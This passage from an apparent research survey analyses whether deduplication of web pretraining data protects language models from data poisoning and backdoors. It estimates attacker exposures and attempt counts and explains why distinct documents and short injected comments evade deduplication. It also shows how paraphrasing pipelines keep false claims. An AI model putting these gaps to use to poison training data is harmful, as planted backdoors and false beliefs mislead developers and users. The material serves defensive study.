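The developers treat a page's persistence over the years as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), however, found that the largest clusters were generally of lower quality. Its developers also repeat documents according to cluster size, but they set the weights by how often their quality filters reject documents from clusters of each size. This gives an attacker less reason to publish a very large number of copies.

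### What happens to 250 published texts

Suppose an attacker publishes 250 texts, four crawls capture each one unchanged, every capture passes the quality filters, and training lasts two epochs. Without deduplication, there would be 250 × 4 × 2 = 2,000 exposures. The table shows what is left if whole-document deduplication works perfectly.

| What the attacker publishes | Distinct documents | Exposures after removal within each crawl | Exposures after removal across all crawls |
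|---|---|---|---|
| 250 identical pages | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| The same passage on 250 different pages | 250 | 2,000 | 500 |
| 250 distinct pages | 250 | 2,000 | 500 |

If identical pages appear in *c* crawls and a model trains for *e* epochs, it sees their text *ce* times when duplicates are removed within each crawl, and *e* times when they are removed across all crawls. Neither formula contains the number of pages, so publishing more copies doesn't help the attacker as long as each crawl captures at least one. Reaching 250 exposures would take 250 epochs with removal across all crawls or, for example, 63 crawls and four epochs with removal within each crawl. Common Crawl has released about nine crawls a year since 2019, so 63 crawls would take about seven years.

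When an attacker's pages are distinct, deduplication removes only repeated captures of each page. The gibberish poisons that worked with 250 documents were distinct in this sense. They shared almost nothing but the trigger, so every deduplication method that compares wording would keep all of them.

Global deduplication can raise the poison's share of the corpus. If it cuts the clean text from 20 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but leaves 250 distinct poisoned documents, their share becomes up to five times as large. Souly and colleagues found that the share hardly affects whether a backdoor works, so the increase probably makes little difference.

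The few copies of an identical page that survive deduplication may each still have almost as much effect as a distinct document. In the linear model, a second copy added 91% as much effect as a second distinct document, and the effect of copies declined only as the model fitted the text. So deduplication protects the model mainly by reducing the number of copies.

### The same passage on different pages

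The attacker does best in the middle row of the table, where writing one passage yields as many exposures as 250 distinct pages. Whole-document comparison misses the repetition because the shared passage is only a small part of each page. Two 1,000-word pages with the same 38-word comment share 34 of their 5-grams and have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.02. With FineWeb's settings, the chance that they match is practically zero. This is why document-level deduplication made no difference to the comments that Graf and colleagues inserted into web pages.

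Deduplication can miss even much larger overlaps. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) used MinHash to remove near-duplicates from a corpus of about 298,000 Polish documents from before 1918. Afterwards, about 6% of a sample of 2,944 documents still had at least half of their content in the training text. MinHash can miss a short document copied whole into a much longer one, because the two have a low Jaccard similarity.

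Removing repeated passages can close this gap. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a drop-down menu of months that appeared 156,000 times in Common Crawl, which the developers could find only by matching passages. Such a step removes only repeated passages that meet a minimum length, so it can miss short comments. The comments that Graf and colleagues used averaged about 50 tokens, which is the minimum in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*. They were probably less than half the 500-byte minimum in *Olmo 3*.

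The first version of Dolma was stricter and removed every exact repeat of a paragraph. *Dolma* (2024) reports that this step eliminated 18.7% of the paragraphs left after repeated web addresses were removed. It would keep only one copy of a comment that forms its own paragraph, wherever the copies appeared. But it also deletes harmless repeats, such as bylines. The developers ran this step last because removing paragraphs can interfere with analysing a document's content.

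Developers are still working on this trade-off. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) proposes a method that uses both the length of a repeated passage and how often it occurs. Such a method could treat a short comment on thousands of pages differently from a phrase two authors happened to share.

### Memorization after deduplication

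The best evidence that deduplication changes what a model learns comes from tests of verbatim memorization. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* compares three 1.5-billion-parameter models, trained on the original C4, on C4 without near-duplicate documents, and on C4 without repeated passages. Each model generated 100,000 texts without a prompt. The table shows the share of generated tokens in 50-token sequences copied from the training data.

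| Training data | After one epoch | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|
| Original C4 | 1.93% | 1.57% |
| Near-duplicate documents removed | 0.19% | 0.26% |
| Repeated passages removed | 0.14% | 0.17% |

Both methods reduced copying about tenfold after one epoch. With the two deduplicated datasets, copying rose in the second epoch, as one would expect if repeating the data restores some of the lost exposures. But the rise was small, and copying fell with the original data over the same period, so other differences between the runs could explain the rise.

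Carlini and colleagues used prompts to test the same three models on sequences chosen by how many copies the original C4 had contained. Of the sequences with fewer than 35 copies, the model trained without repeated passages recited 1.2%, compared with 3.6% for the model trained on the original data. Deduplication helped for sequences with up to about 100 copies but made no difference beyond that. Sequences with at least 408 copies were the most likely to come out word for word.

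This is surprising, because deduplication should help most with the texts that have the most copies. Carlini and colleagues suggest that any method fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes of text will miss some duplicates, partly because there are several reasonable definitions of a duplicate. For example, removing repeated passages of 50 identical tokens leaves versions of a text that differ more often than once every 50 tokens. If the software misses 2% of the versions of a text, a text with 30 versions will usually have no extra copies left, but one with 1,000 will have about 20. Heavily copied passages also tend to have many near-duplicates, as Shilov and colleagues found in SlimPajama. Some heavily copied passages are also easier to predict.

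Results look more encouraging for OPT, a family of models trained on a deduplicated corpus that overlaps with The Pile. Even the 66-billion-parameter version reproduced a smaller share of sequences from The Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo model did. But OPT's developers had also added and removed whole data sources, so Carlini and colleagues could not tell how much of the difference came from deduplication.

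These tests show that deduplication makes it harder to get a model to recite one specific text. They provide less evidence about its effect on backdoors, which can come from many texts that share no long passage.

### How many attempts 250 documents take

For an attacker who posts comments, the low chance that a comment ends up in the training data is a bigger obstacle than deduplication. The estimates of Graf and colleagues imply an inclusion probability of about 0.13%, so getting 250 documents included would take an average of about 250/0.0013, or 190,000, attempts. Being 95% sure of at least 250 would take about 10% more attempts if each one succeeds or fails independently.

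Text extraction keeps most comments, which then go through three filters. Simple rules on features such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of what was left. These filters apply to whole pages, so the host page may matter more than the comment. The filters kept 7.2% of pages with their original comments, not much more than the 5.5% they kept of pages with inserted ones. Graf and colleagues also had a language model revise its comments over several rounds using feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

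The number of attempts could be higher or lower. Graf and colleagues counted a page as open to the attacker if it had comments, but only about 23% of the pages with comments in their larger survey accepted them without an account. An attacker limited to those pages would need about 820,000 attempts. On the other hand, their estimate covers a single crawl. If a page appears in about four crawls and the developer removes duplicates only within each crawl, one successful comment produces about four copies. An attacker who needed 250 exposures, rather than 250 different pages, would then need only about 50,000 attempts.

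The estimate also depends on Dolma 3's particular filters. It doesn't show how varied the comments must be, because one comment repeated on every page would survive at about the same rate as a different comment on each page.

### One poison, several wordings

Some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages, usually to improve the writing or to get more training text from good sources. If this happens after deduplication, it can turn the one remaining copy of a poisoned document into several differently worded versions.

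Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on pages that had already passed the filters. They split each page into paragraphs, had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase every paragraph once in the style of Wikipedia, and checked what was left of the poison:

| Kind of poison | What had to survive | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|
| False or biased claim | The claim | 65.3% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The answer | 70.0% |
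| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repetition of the user's text after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |

Rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish and most of the triggers, since a model asked for good English tends to drop meaningless strings. Many harmful answers remained without the trigger that was supposed to elicit them. A trigger made of ordinary words might survive more often than a rare string, but Graf and colleagues did not test one.

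If a developer makes *k* paraphrases of each page and keeps the original, one page with a false claim becomes on average 1 + 0.653*k* texts that make the claim. With four paraphrases, that is about 3.6 texts. If an attacker published 250 identical pages and the developer deleted all but one, the remaining page would still produce more than three wordings of the claim on average.

Paraphrases may add little more than copies would, judging by Lee and colleagues' pretraining experiments, but new kinds of text helped their models draw inferences. K2's developers added such text to the roughly 22% of their web documents that they selected as high quality. They had a language model write several questions and answers about each one and attached these to the end of the document. Their training mix contains documents both with and without these additions.

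As a check, another model judged whether the document fully supported each question and answer, and the average score was above 95%. This can catch answers that the first model invented, but it can't catch false claims already in the document, so an answer that accurately repeats a poisoned page would pass.

User comments can become training questions too. One *Olmo 3* dataset consists of multiple-choice questions in seven formats, which GPT-4o-mini generated from posts and comments on academic Reddit forums. The dataset supplied about 6% of the tokens in a later stage of training, when new text may have more influence on the finished model.

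### What a defender gains

Deduplication stops an attacker from multiplying exposures by republishing the same page. If the developer removes duplicates across the whole dataset, only one copy remains, and the model trains on it more than once only if the developer repeats it. This helps against an attacker who wants the model to recite a particular text, because rewording the copies to avoid deletion also weakens memorization of that text.

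Deduplication offers much less protection against an attacker who wants to teach a behaviour and can write distinct documents. Language models have made such documents easy to produce, and Graf and colleagues note that an attacker could use one to write comments at scale without duplicates.

If an attacker republishes an existing article with a few added words, the rule for choosing which copy to keep also affects whether the altered version stays in the training data. Olmo 3's developers kept the most recent version of each near-duplicate, which would favour the altered article. K2's developers also preferred the newer of two web pages, but chose a copy from a curated source over either. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes ranking documents by source and quality, which would favour the original if it came from a better source.

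Deleting duplicates can also destroy evidence of an attack. Hundreds of copies of one passage on unrelated sites may indicate a coordinated campaign, but nobody will see the pattern if the software keeps one copy and discards the count. FineWeb2's developers store the size of each cluster with the document they keep, and K2's recorded statistics for every cluster. Both did this to decide how often to repeat documents, but the same records could help a developer find suspicious text before training.

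Document-level deduplication doesn't detect comments, so they require other measures. Graf and colleagues suggest separating comments from the main text during extraction, and comparing successive captures of a page to find text that users have added, but they tested neither measure. Both would work on varied comments as well as identical ones, because neither relies on finding duplicates.
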